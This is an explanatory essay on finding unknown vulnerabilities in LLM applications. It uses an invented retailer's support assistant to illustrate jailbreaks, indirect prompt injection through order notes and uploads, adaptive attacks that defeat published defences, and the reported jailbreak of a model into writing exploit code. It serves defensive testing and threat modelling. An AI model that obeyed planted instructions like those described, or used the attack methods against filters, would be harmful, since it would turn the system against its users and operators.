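# Finding unknown vulnerabilities in LLM applications: testing, staffing and triage at scale

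## LLM applications, their attackers, and two kinds of security work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a likely next piece and adding it. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, including its instructions, data sources, tools and filters. Customer-service chatbots are the familiar example, and coding and email assistants are built the same way. Some people attack these products for gain, and others to see whether they can. The company that runs one can often block an attack it has already seen, but weaknesses nobody has reported yet are harder to deal with. Someone, preferably on the company's side, has to find them, work out which ones matter, repair what can be repaired, and make an honest guess at how many are left.

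### The parts of an application

The example throughout is an invented retailer that runs a support assistant. The assistant reads customers' chat messages, the files they upload, emails to the support address, the shop's own help pages, and the notes that staff, couriers and marketplace sellers attach to orders. It can look up orders and issue refunds.

The model at the centre probably belongs to someone else. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a fairly small number of general-purpose models support many products, and that different organisations often train the model, host it and build the application. A weakness in one model can therefore appear in many products, and each product adds weaknesses of its own. Our retailer rents access to a model and cannot change the model itself, but it controls nearly everything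 around it.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message first goes through a filter, a separate program, usually a trained classifier, that blocks inputs or outputs it scores as harmful. If the message passes, the application's code assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's plain-language instructions for the job and might include a rule that refunds end after thirty days. It then adds the conversation so far. Next, it searches the help pages for passages about damaged goods and adds them to the input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, it adds the order record with all its notes. The model receives this as one long text and continues it.

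The continuation may be a reply to the customer. It may instead be a request, in a fixed format, for one of the tools: look up this order, refund that amount. Ordinary code parses the request, carries it out and pastes the result back into the text, and the model runs again. An application that goes round this loop to complete a task is an agent. Once a reply emerges, a second filter may score it before the customer sees it. (Filters err in both directions, missing some harmful text and blocking some that is harmless.)

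The model receives the operator's thirty-day rule and a courier's note about a locked gate as parts of one text, so an attacker who can supply data can also try to supply instructions. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications to this shared channel.

### Who attacks, and from where

Anyone who opens the chat window is a possible attacker. So is anyone who can get a sentence into an email, file or order note, which is a much larger and less defined group. NIST's taxonomy calls the chat user's capability "query access". It uses "resource control" for the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will later read. Attackers may also control some of the training data or the model's parameters. Those capabilities mostly concern the company that trains the model, but the retailer has to consider them when deciding which supplier to trust.

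The taxonomy also sorts attackers by goal. Some want to make a system unusable for other people, for instance by planting text that sets the model on a long and pointless task. Others want it to produce wrong results, which for the retailer could mean a refund nobody is owed or a customer sent to a fraudulent website. Others want private information, and the retailer's system prompt can leak as well as its customers' addresses. NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. It would be prudent to write the system prompt as though customers will read it.

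The remaining goal is misuse, in which the attacker wants the system to produce material that its owner has restricted. The taxonomy treats this goal as specific to generative AI.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes a system produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is the user. Suppose the retailer has told its assistant to discuss only orders and stay polite, but a customer gets it to write a rude limerick about the retailer's delivery vans. No money is stolen and nobody is hurt, though a screenshot may circulate. A jailbreak is far more serious when the restricted material is dangerous.

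In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads turn it against the user or the operator. In the retailer's case, a marketplace seller might add a sentence to an order note telling the assistant to recommend the seller's umbrellas. When the buyer later asks when the parcel will come, the code pastes the order record, including the note, into the model's input, and the assistant replies with a delivery date and a recommendation for the umbrellas. The buyer did nothing unusual and cannot see why this happened. If the note instead made the assistant send the seller a refund, the attack would be theft.

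*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the intentions of the system's designer, from a prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the intentions of the user. Some cases are less clear. If a customer uploads a "receipt" containing hidden instructions, the user is the attacker and the retailer is the victim. That counts as prompt injection here because the instructions arrive in the uploaded document rather than in the chat.

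Writers disagree about these terms. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's own attempts to override the operator's instructions, and "indirect prompt injection" for the umbrella case. The software developer Simon Willison complained that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition partly resolves this by putting jailbreaks in a broader class of "direct prompting attacks", but the older usage is still common. Separating jailbreaking from prompt injection is useful in practice because a company can suspend a customer who keeps trying jailbreaks, whereas suspending the buyer in the umbrella case would punish the victim and leave the note in place.

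### Why a model's failure is not an ordinary bug

Security staff who come to LLM applications from web development will already know a comparable attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types something into a web form that the database then executes as a command. There too, the system treats data as an instruction, and NIST calls the underlying flaw similar.

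In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks the comparison between the two attacks is dangerous. He accepts that they are similar but objects to what people infer about the fix. Databases distinguish commands from values, so a developer can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever the visitor typed. No input can then run as a command. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). He concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

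He hedges this argument, which is based on how the models work and does not prove that no future design could separate the two. But it explains why much of the usual process for handling bugs works poorly here. If the retailer's web shop subtracts a discount twice when a customer double-clicks, a developer can find the responsible line, reproduce the fault at will, change the line, and add a test that will catch the fault if it returns. The umbrella recommendations instead come from a very large number of parameters set by training, not from a line of code, and nobody at the retailer can inspect those parameters.

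A vulnerability also doesn't always have a dependable trigger. Applications commonly pick at random among likely continuations, so the same note may produce umbrellas one day and nothing the next. Nasr and colleagues remark that small changes to a prompt can also shift a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. A tester's failure to reproduce a report is therefore only weak evidence that the report is wrong.

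The retailer can patch the flaw by blocking the seller's exact sentence, but David C warns against relying on this because an attacker can rephrase it endlessly. The model's supplier can train the model to give less weight to instructions found in documents, which may make the attack rarer without ruling it out.

Many faults in LLM applications are nevertheless ordinary. If the refund tool doesn't check that an order belongs to the customer in the chat, developers can locate and patch the omission as they would any other, even if someone discovered it by talking to the model. David C's advice favours this more tractable kind of work. He describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. Since the confusion will persist, he argues, designers should focus on fixed rules in conventional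 code that limit what the confused program can do. If the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for an LLM.

He also recalls that SQL injection, the easier problem because it had a known and complete remedy, still took a long time to control. Attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches.

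### Preventive and detective work

If no repair closes the whole class of attacks, a company needs both to stop attacks and to keep learning which ones get through. Security standards make roughly this distinction. Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024), a general catalogue of security outcomes for organisations, uses "Protect" for safeguards that prevent adverse events or make them less likely and less damaging, and "Detect" for finding and analysing possible attacks and compromises. ISO 27002, an international standard, divides its 93 security controls by timing. According to the audit firm Schellman, preventive controls act before a threat occurs, detective controls when it occurs, and corrective controls afterwards. FedVTE, a US government training service, gives log monitoring and motion detectors as examples of detective controls.

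In all of these, a detective control detects an event that is under way or has already happened. Looking for weaknesses when no attack is under way is a different activity, which NIST's framework places separately, under Identify. That heading covers identifying, validating and recording an organisation's vulnerabilities, as well as handling outsiders' reports of weaknesses and drawing lessons from security tests.

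Detective work has a broader meaning here than in the standards: any measure that reveals weaknesses or attacks. It includes monitoring live use, which would also count as detective under the standards, and discovery, the search for unknown flaws before anyone has attacked. Preventive work means measures that stop an attempted attack. Auditors will treat discovery and detection as separate, so anyone using these terms in an audit should do the same.

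The two are grouped together because both produce knowledge that a company has to act on before it protects anybody. The retailer's preventive work consists of its filters, a limit on refunds, and a rule in the code that keeps one customer's orders out of another's chat. Its detective work might consist of two testers who spend a week trying to get refunds they are not owed, and an employee who checks the logs for odd patterns of refunds. The same software can serve both purposes, as when a filter blocks a message and its record of blocked messages helps whoever is looking for new attacks. NIST's framework recommends that organisations protect, identify and detect continuously and at the same time, rather than finish one before starting the next.

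### The vocabulary of testing

In red teaming, people or programs working to defend a system deliberately attack it. The retailer's two testers are a small red team. Software can do part of this work. In the automated form that NIST's taxonomy describes, one model writes attacks, the system under test responds, and a judge scores the response to decide whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a model or a simple rule.

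A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the attack in response to how the defence behaves. The two can give very different results for the same defence. Nasr and colleagues re-examined Meta SecAlign, a model its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on the static attacks of a public benchmark, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks based on the results reached 96%.

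The attack success rate is the share of either attack attempts or attack goals that succeed, and a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which. If an attack on the refund tool works once in a hundred tries, its success rate per attempt is 1%. But an attacker with one goal can try 300 times in an afternoon, and if the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent (someone who adapts should do better, and someone who repeats a hopeless idea will do worse), but the two rates can still be far apart. This distinction matters for the human red teaming in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Over 500 people took part, and together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. The humans' 100% is the group's combined result and doesn't measure how often a single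 try by one person worked.

Every such rate also depends on the judge. The retailer can use a rule to detect an undeserved refund, because the payment would appear in its accounts. A person or another model has to decide whether a reply was insulting or gave dangerous advice, and a model used as a judge can be fooled, like the model it is judging. An automated attacker rewarded for the judge's verdict may end up producing text that deceives the judge without harming the target. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for that reason.

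## Why finding new attacks is harder than filtering known ones

The filter in front of the retailer's assistant receives a message and returns a number. People can train a program to do this, measure how often it errs, and decide whether it errs rarely enough. Searching for attacks nobody has seen yet is a much harder task to define and measure.

### Scores and thresholds

To build a filter, people label texts as attacks or ordinary messages, then train a classifier to give high scores to the attacks and low scores to the rest. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues examined were built this way. Each is a version of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model suited to classifying text, with further training on harmless prompts mixed with known jailbreaks and injections.

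In live use, the filter gives each message a score, such as 0 to 1, and blocks those above a threshold the retailer chooses. It misses attacks that score below the threshold (missed attacks, or false negatives) and blocks harmless messages that score above it (false alarms, or false positives). Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the scores of attacks and harmless messages overlap. For example, a customer who writes "please ignore my earlier message, it was the toaster that broke" uses words that also appear in prompt injections.

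The retailer can estimate both error rates by keeping some labelled examples out of the training and running the filter on them. The estimates hold for messages that resemble those examples. If nobody has collected a certain kind of attack, it is missing from both the training and test examples, so the filter may do badly on it even when the test results look excellent.

### One day's traffic

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. Ninety are of known kinds, of which the filter catches 99%. Ten are new, and it catches 20% of those. It also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. (All of these figures are invented, and a real retailer would not know several of them.)

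| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 90 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| New attacks | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Only 10 of the retailer's 100 daily attacks are new, but they account for eight of the roughly nine that get through. Raising the catch rate for known attacks from 99% to 99.9% would stop less than one more attack a day, while raising the rate for new attacks from 20% to 50% would stop three more. But engineers need examples of the new attacks to make that improvement, and the retailer doesn't have them.

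The blocked requests are a poor place to look for new attacks. Of roughly 5,091 such requests, 91 are attacks, or about one in 56, so an employee who reads through them will mostly see harmless messages. When attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than detected attacks, which is known as the base-rate effect.

Attacks are harder to find among the requests that got through. Only nine of these nearly 995,000 messages are attacks, so someone who reads a random 1,000 each day should find one about every four months, provided they recognise it. There are better ways to monitor than reading at random, but they require some idea of what to look for.

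The ten new attacks will also multiply, because a person who finds one that works can repeat it or share it. The next day's traffic could contain fifty copies. Once someone at the retailer notices the attack, it becomes a labelled example, and retraining can help the filter catch it as well as it catches known attacks. The damage depends a good deal on how long that takes.

### What a search for unknown attacks has to do without

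A tester has to think of the attack message, while a filter only has to judge the message it receives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of just twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, and nobody searches by trying them all, but Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target at each, to tune a string of that length, or 256,000 queries in total. Real attacks can be pages long, span several messages, or be contained in an uploaded file.

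The tester also has no labelled examples of the attacks they are looking for, though examples of old attacks help more than one might expect. When Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks their automated search had produced, they noticed no strategy that was completely new to the published literature. The search had mostly adapted familiar ideas to the particular defence and put them in new words. So "new" in the table above may mean only that an attack's wording falls outside what the filter learned from.

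The tester's main problem is not knowing how many flaws exist. If the retailer's two testers find six flaws in a week, they can't tell whether they have found six out of seven or six out of seven hundred. A filter's catch rate can be calculated because someone counted the attacks in the test set beforehand. A week in which the testers find nothing is just as hard to interpret, since the system may be strong, or the testers may be weak or unlucky. Nasr and colleagues state that no amount of testing can prove a defence robust, and that the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

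As a result, the work has no natural end. A team building a filter can stop once it reaches a target such as a 99% catch rate at 0.5% false alarms, whereas testers stop when they run out of money or time. When the retailer adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, or its supplier updates the model, part of what the testers learned no longer applies.

Searching does have one advantage, which is that a successful attack is often much easier to recognise than to invent. An automated attacker can therefore try things, see what works and try again. Success is especially easy to recognise when the attack leaves a clear record, such as an unearned refund in the accounts. Judges of free text make more mistakes.

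### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions, built their study on that loop. They first released it in October 2025, and it is also a USENIX Security 2026 paper. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, using methods that could adjust to each defence.

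Every attack in the study repeats four steps: propose candidate texts, score how close each came to success, select the promising ones, and update the way of proposing more. The four families of attack differ in how they carry out these steps. Gradient-based methods use the target's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. They need access to those calculations and, in the authors' experience, are still unreliable. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to propose attacks, updating its parameters according to the scores. Search methods keep a pool of candidates and have a model rewrite the better ones. The fourth family is human attackers, who competed for over $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

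The defences also came in four kinds, one of which adds or rearranges instructions in the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks had succeeded for as few as 1% of goals against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded for over 95%. Against a third prompting defence, RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded for 98% of the harmful requests tried and the gradient method for 96%.

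Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign, which went from 2% to 96%, is one of these. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every goal tested against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. A smaller group relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a hidden test task. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and compares the actions from the two runs. With Llama-3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search beat MELON for 76% of goals when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and for 95% when the attacker had a description of the design.

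The researchers tested each filter in an agent that did simulated office work on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing a calendar. Some of the material in these tasks contains planted instructions. Each success rate below is the share of attack goals achieved, with up to 800 queries allowed per goal. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
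|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack on Gemini and still let the search through for most goals. It was also the best of the four at resisting the search, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without. PromptGuard left the agent's work almost untouched and stopped very little. (Protect AI's 81% on GPT-5 Mini doesn't mean that the filter helped attackers. The researchers left out some goals that this filter made impossible, so its row covers a slightly different set.)

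On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack succeeded for 0% of goals in every row of the table, including the row with no filter. The search succeeded for three-quarters of the goals, so anyone who had run only the static test would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe without a filter.

Most submissions in the human contest failed. Against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, between 0.2% and 1.4% worked, depending on the challenge. But hundreds of people took part, and together they succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because the search had only one run at each scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them reached 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The researchers think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably.

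### How far these results carry

The study deliberately gave attackers several advantages. It assumed they had large computing resources because it was testing whether a defence could hold, not how many resources were needed to break it. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A real attacker usually learns only whether the message went through, which is a much poorer guide to what to change next. The human contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which a marketplace seller who plants a sentence in an order note normally can't do.

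These objections weaken the result less than they seem to. When the search succeeded on Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was between 21 and 46, depending on the filter. A patient person could send that many in an evening. Contest participants, who were given no scores and did not know which defences they might be facing, still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters.

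A better objection is that the researchers tested the defences singly, while a careful company uses several. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but most of their published figures are for one defence at a time. A partial exception is Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3 70B with extra training against injections. The researchers ran both it and the original model behind each filter, which shows what the extra training added. It barely changed the search's success rate, which was 94% for both models behind Protect AI, 82% for both behind Model Armor, and, behind PIGuard, 61% for the original model and 64% for Meta SecAlign. However, the typical number of queries rose two- to threefold. This suggests that the extra layer made attacks take more queries without preventing many of them, which still helps a company that watches for people who keep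 trying.

The twelve defences also leave out "plan-then-execute" designs, which would have done well. In these designs, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so text in that material cannot add an action. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. An assistant that must read an email to find out what the customer wants cannot plan everything beforehand.

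Most of the defences came from academic papers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The most heavily defended public systems of 2026 work differently.

### The safety margin

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It needed strong safeguards because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic gives it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as layers, none of which is perfect alone. Training makes the model decline dangerous requests, classifiers check requests and replies during the conversation, and staff or software look for patterns of misuse afterwards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), requests that trigger the safeguards go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic ran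 internal and external adversarial tests before the release.

Anthropic also deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe pass. It calls this band a safety margin and says that Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifiers score slightly too low. An attacker also has to shift the blocking boundary further to gain much, because a slight shift unblocks only the requests nearest the boundary, which were probably harmless anyway.

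Within days, in a similar case, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's tests showed that much weaker models could write the same demonstration, and the company classed the result as a minor jailbreak that had reached into the margin. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms in routine coding. The 99% figure measures how well a filter handles an attack after someone has reported it, so it belongs in the first row of the table of one day's traffic.

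Anthropic also said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That is a better result than any in the study by Nasr and colleagues, but the findings don't conflict because the study didn't test this system. The evidence is also early. Anthropic had suspended access for everyone on 12 June, three days after the release, because of a US export order, so the claim rested mostly on expert testing and very little on public use. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

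The retailer may not be able to copy much of this. A safety margin works when the dangerous requests share a recognisable subject, such as exploiting software, and the operator is willing to refuse some harmless requests related to it. The retailer mainly fears that someone will get a refund they aren't owed, but its assistant handles refund requests every day, and a wide margin around them would block legitimate customers. Nasr and colleagues met the same difficulty in their office tasks, where many successful injections looked like ordinary administrative notes. A filter could not have flagged them without also flagging many real notes.

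### What legitimate users pay

Anthropic's users noticed the margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Fortune (2026) reported. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's own figure that the fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic later revised the biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests, while keeping a margin.

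Percentages of requests are easy to confuse with percentages of sessions. At the retailer's false-alarm rate of 0.5% per request, a customer who sends ten messages has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995¹⁰, if the errors are independent).

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, made the session their unit for this reason. They work at Lakera, a security company that runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a language model out of a password. They score a defence in two ways. The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never succeed in a session, however often they try. The session completion rate is the share of legitimate users who get through a session without a block. A developer then chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defence with the highest value of

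(1 − λ) × security + λ × usability,

where the two rates can stand for security and usability. A system that blocks everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The formula doesn't tell anyone what λ should be, but it does force them to choose one.

For five weeks in late 2024, the researchers randomly assigned players to different models, tasks and orders of defences, and collected 279,675 attack prompts from about 15,000 people. An attack worked if it gave the player the password needed to reach the next level. Because all the players were attackers, the researchers tested legitimate use with 1,000 general chatbot prompts and 60 borderline but harmless prompts they had written. Most defences performed much worse on the borderline prompts than on the general ones. One defence blocked any message containing the word "secret", so it would also block a request for Secret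 Santa ideas. A retailer that measures false alarms on general chat may therefore underestimate them, and its own customers' messages would make a better test.

A defence can affect harmless requests without blocking them. Several of the game's defences were only system prompt instructions telling the model to guard the password. With the longer version of those instructions, the model's answers to harmless questions became noticeably shorter and differed more in content from an undefended model's answers. Length and similarity are rough measures of quality, and a shorter answer can be better, but a company that counts only refusals would miss the change.

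The study also suggests ways to improve security. The three middle defences in the game (a word check, a second model acting as a checker, and the long instructions) blocked different attacks, and only 14.5% of the attacks in a re-run were blocked by all three. Depending on the task, 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached the level that combined them got past it. Narrower tasks were also harder to attack. With GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.5 levels against an open-ended assistant and about one against an assistant that only summarised text. When the researchers simulated ending a session after three blocked messages, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attacks that had slipped past every message-by-message check, though this rule would also end the sessions of innocent users with unlucky wording.

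Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that these findings all come from one game about passwords, and that they put more effort into some defences than others. The percentages won't transfer to a refund tool, but the advice to measure sessions, using one's own users, probably still applies.

### What theory rules out

Two groups of theorists have argued that even better filters cannot close the gap completely. Each group makes assumptions that affect how practitioners should interpret its result.

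*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge a text by its meaning. It starts with programs, since language models can write them. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can always determine correctly whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Being harmful when run is such a property, so no filter can judge every program correctly. The theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers. It also concerns all possible programs, so a filter could still be right about nearly every program people actually request. Antivirus software is subject to the same theorem and has been useful for decades.

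Their second argument holds for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and the user can decode it. A harmful text is still harmful when encoded, and any innocent-looking output could encode a harmful text under some code. A filter that receives only the output cannot determine whether the user has the key, so it would have to block every output to be certain of blocking all the harmful ones.

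The proof assumes that the model can apply arbitrary codes reliably, which the models of 2023 often could not do, though the authors point out that a model with a code interpreter might. It also assumes that the filter sees only the output. A filter that also reads the user's instructions has more information, and the proof doesn't cover it. An operator can restore certainty by allowing only replies from an approved list, but that removes most of the reason for using a language model. The proof gives no estimate of how often a real filter would fail.

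Glukhov and colleagues describe a further problem that stricter checking of individual texts cannot solve. A user may ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble something harmful from them. The retailer would face a similar problem if it capped each refund at £50 and somebody requested six of £40. Each request would pass, and the retailer could detect the pattern only by linking them. The researchers conclude that filtering should be treated as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, rather than a classification problem that a better classifier will solve.

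A filter checks every request, so operators want it to use much less computation than the model it protects. Anthropic, for example, describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider harmful prompts whose instructions are locked in cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no known short cut. They prove that there can be a model that has time to solve the puzzles in such prompts, while any significantly faster filter does not and so cannot distinguish the prompts from innocent ones.

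The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers widely believe, and that the filter is faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. It also relies on a model that the authors built for the purpose, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They do not show that any commercial model behaves this way. They reply that contrived weaknesses often turn up in practice, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed only theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The warning is fair, but one precedent is little evidence of how likely the same is to happen here.

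That proof does not cover slower, more powerful filters, so Ball and colleagues add a second proof for filters that check the model's outputs, which holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. They construct a model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the model's harmful answers from safe ones. Neither the filter nor the model can consult the standard directly. This setup fits a business plan whose bad effects emerge only years later better than it fits an undeserved refund, which will show up in the retailer's accounts by the evening.

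## Deciding where to look and what counts as a failure

The retailer's two testers have a week, and nobody can give them a list of the flaws to look for. They can still write down what the retailer could lose and how somebody might cause that loss, which security staff call threat modelling. Without this step, they could easily spend the week on the attacks they already know.

### From harm back to attack

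Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a possible real-world harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. This may feel less natural to security testers than starting from attack techniques, but the same technique can matter a great deal in one product and hardly at all in another. One of the paper's examples is a single model that could help with creative writing or summarise patient records.

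For the retailer, working backwards means making four lists and then writing some tests:

1. What the retailer must protect: its money, its customers' personal data and safety, its reputation, and the service itself.
2. Who might attack: chat users, marketplace sellers, couriers, anyone who knows the support email address, and anyone who has stolen a staff password.
3. Every route by which text reaches the model, including text that the retailer's own staff wrote.
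4. Every action the model can take. Looking up orders and issuing refunds are obvious. The list should also include whatever the application does automatically with a reply, such as displaying a picture.
5. For each harmful outcome, a test that shows whether it happened. The testers should write these before they start attacking, or they may be tempted to count whatever they manage to achieve.

People who mean no harm belong on the second list too. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users, including a person in distress who turns to a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it. A shopper might ask in good faith whether a toaster with a scorched cord is safe to use, and a filter trained on attacks is unlikely to block that question.

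### 120 combinations and one week

Text reaches the retailer's assistant by five routes: chat messages, uploaded files, emails, help pages and order notes. The testers choose six harmful outcomes. They also distinguish four kinds of account (guest, customer, marketplace seller and staff), because the account determines which orders and tools the assistant can reach. That makes 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations. In one of them, an order note makes the assistant leak personal data while a staff member is using it.

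The assistant also works in ten languages, and an attack may take one message, a handful or dozens. Counting each language and conversation length separately gives 3,600 combinations.

Suppose an attempt takes five minutes on average, including the notes. Two people working forty hours each can make 960 attempts in the week, which is eight for each of the 120 combinations, or about one for every four of the 3,600. An even spread would also give a rude reply as much attention as a leaked home address. The testers therefore divide the attempts by consequence:

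| Harmful outcome | Attempts per combination | Test for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data reaches the wrong person | 14 | An invented customer's address turns up outside that customer's account |
| Undeserved refund | 14 | The payment log shows a refund on a test order that is past the thirty-day limit |
| Dangerous product advice | 14 | A reader finds that the reply contradicts a safety warning in the manual |
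| Link to a fraudulent website | 2 | The reply contains a web address that is not on the retailer's approved list |
| Assistant tied up or very expensive to run | 2 | One conversation costs more than a set amount |
| Abusive reply | 2 | A reader finds that the reply breaks a written policy on insults |

Each outcome has 20 combinations of route and account, so the plan uses all 960 attempts. The retailer can't take back a leaked address, and bad advice could injure someone. A single refund is a small loss, but someone who finds a reliable way to get one can do it repeatedly. A fraudulent link could also do a lot of damage, but the retailer already has a filter that removes unapproved links, and the testers assume for now that it works.

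If a flaw works once in twenty tries and the tries are independent, fourteen attempts have about a 51% chance of revealing it, and two attempts have about 10%. Two attempts will mostly catch flaws that work nearly every time. Even in the combinations they test most, testers could miss a flaw that a patient attacker would find.

Languages and conversation lengths don't need separate rows. If the testers rotate through the ten languages, the 840 attempts at the three most serious outcomes will include 84 in each language. That is too few to examine any one combination in Portuguese, but it may be enough to notice that the assistant is much weaker in Portuguese overall. Microsoft's team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that safety training only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three, but say that languages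 with less training data need more study. The retailer might reasonably give its less common languages a larger share of the attempts.

Some tests aren't worth running. A model that cannot read a certain encoding cannot follow instructions written in it, so Bullwinkel and colleagues would skip that test for a small model and keep it for a large one. The plan therefore needs to be reviewed whenever the supplier provides a more capable model.

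### Events and judgements

Four of the six tests in the table check for an event. To test for leaks, the testers add an invented customer to the retailer's order database, with an address that appears nowhere else, and search for that address everywhere it shouldn't be. Security staff call such a planted item a canary. NIST describes a similar method for checking whether a model reveals its training data. Researchers put artificial, easily recognised examples into the data and measure how often the model reproduces them. With both methods, testers can detect a leak without having to decide whether the text was private.

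A program can check for events like these thousands of times at almost no cost, and two people who read the same log should agree on whether one occurred. These checks can still miss failures. A search for the exact address won't find a translated or abbreviated version. The payment log records only refunds that went through, so checking it won't catch the assistant falsely telling a customer that their money is on its way. The search also has to cover every route by which the address could leave the system, not just the chat window.

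Dangerous advice and abuse require a judgement about content. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that most security vulnerabilities are fairly easy to rate for severity, whereas testers may not even agree that a reply is harmful unless they have a detailed policy. Microsoft's team found that a language model works well as a judge of simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has turned to human experts. (How often judges err is a matter for triage.)

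The retailer can make some judgements easier to check by asking testers a narrower question. Testers may disagree about whether advice is dangerous, but they can compare a reply with the manual to see whether it contradicts a safety warning. This check will miss dangers that the manual doesn't mention, so testers should also save replies that pass but still worry them.

Other failures are visible only across many outputs. When Microsoft's testers examined an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts about people such as secretaries and bosses without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. If all 50 pictures of a boss showed a man, that might indicate bias. A test for this kind of failure has to specify the number of runs and the proportion of, say, male bosses that counts as a failure.

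### A published specification

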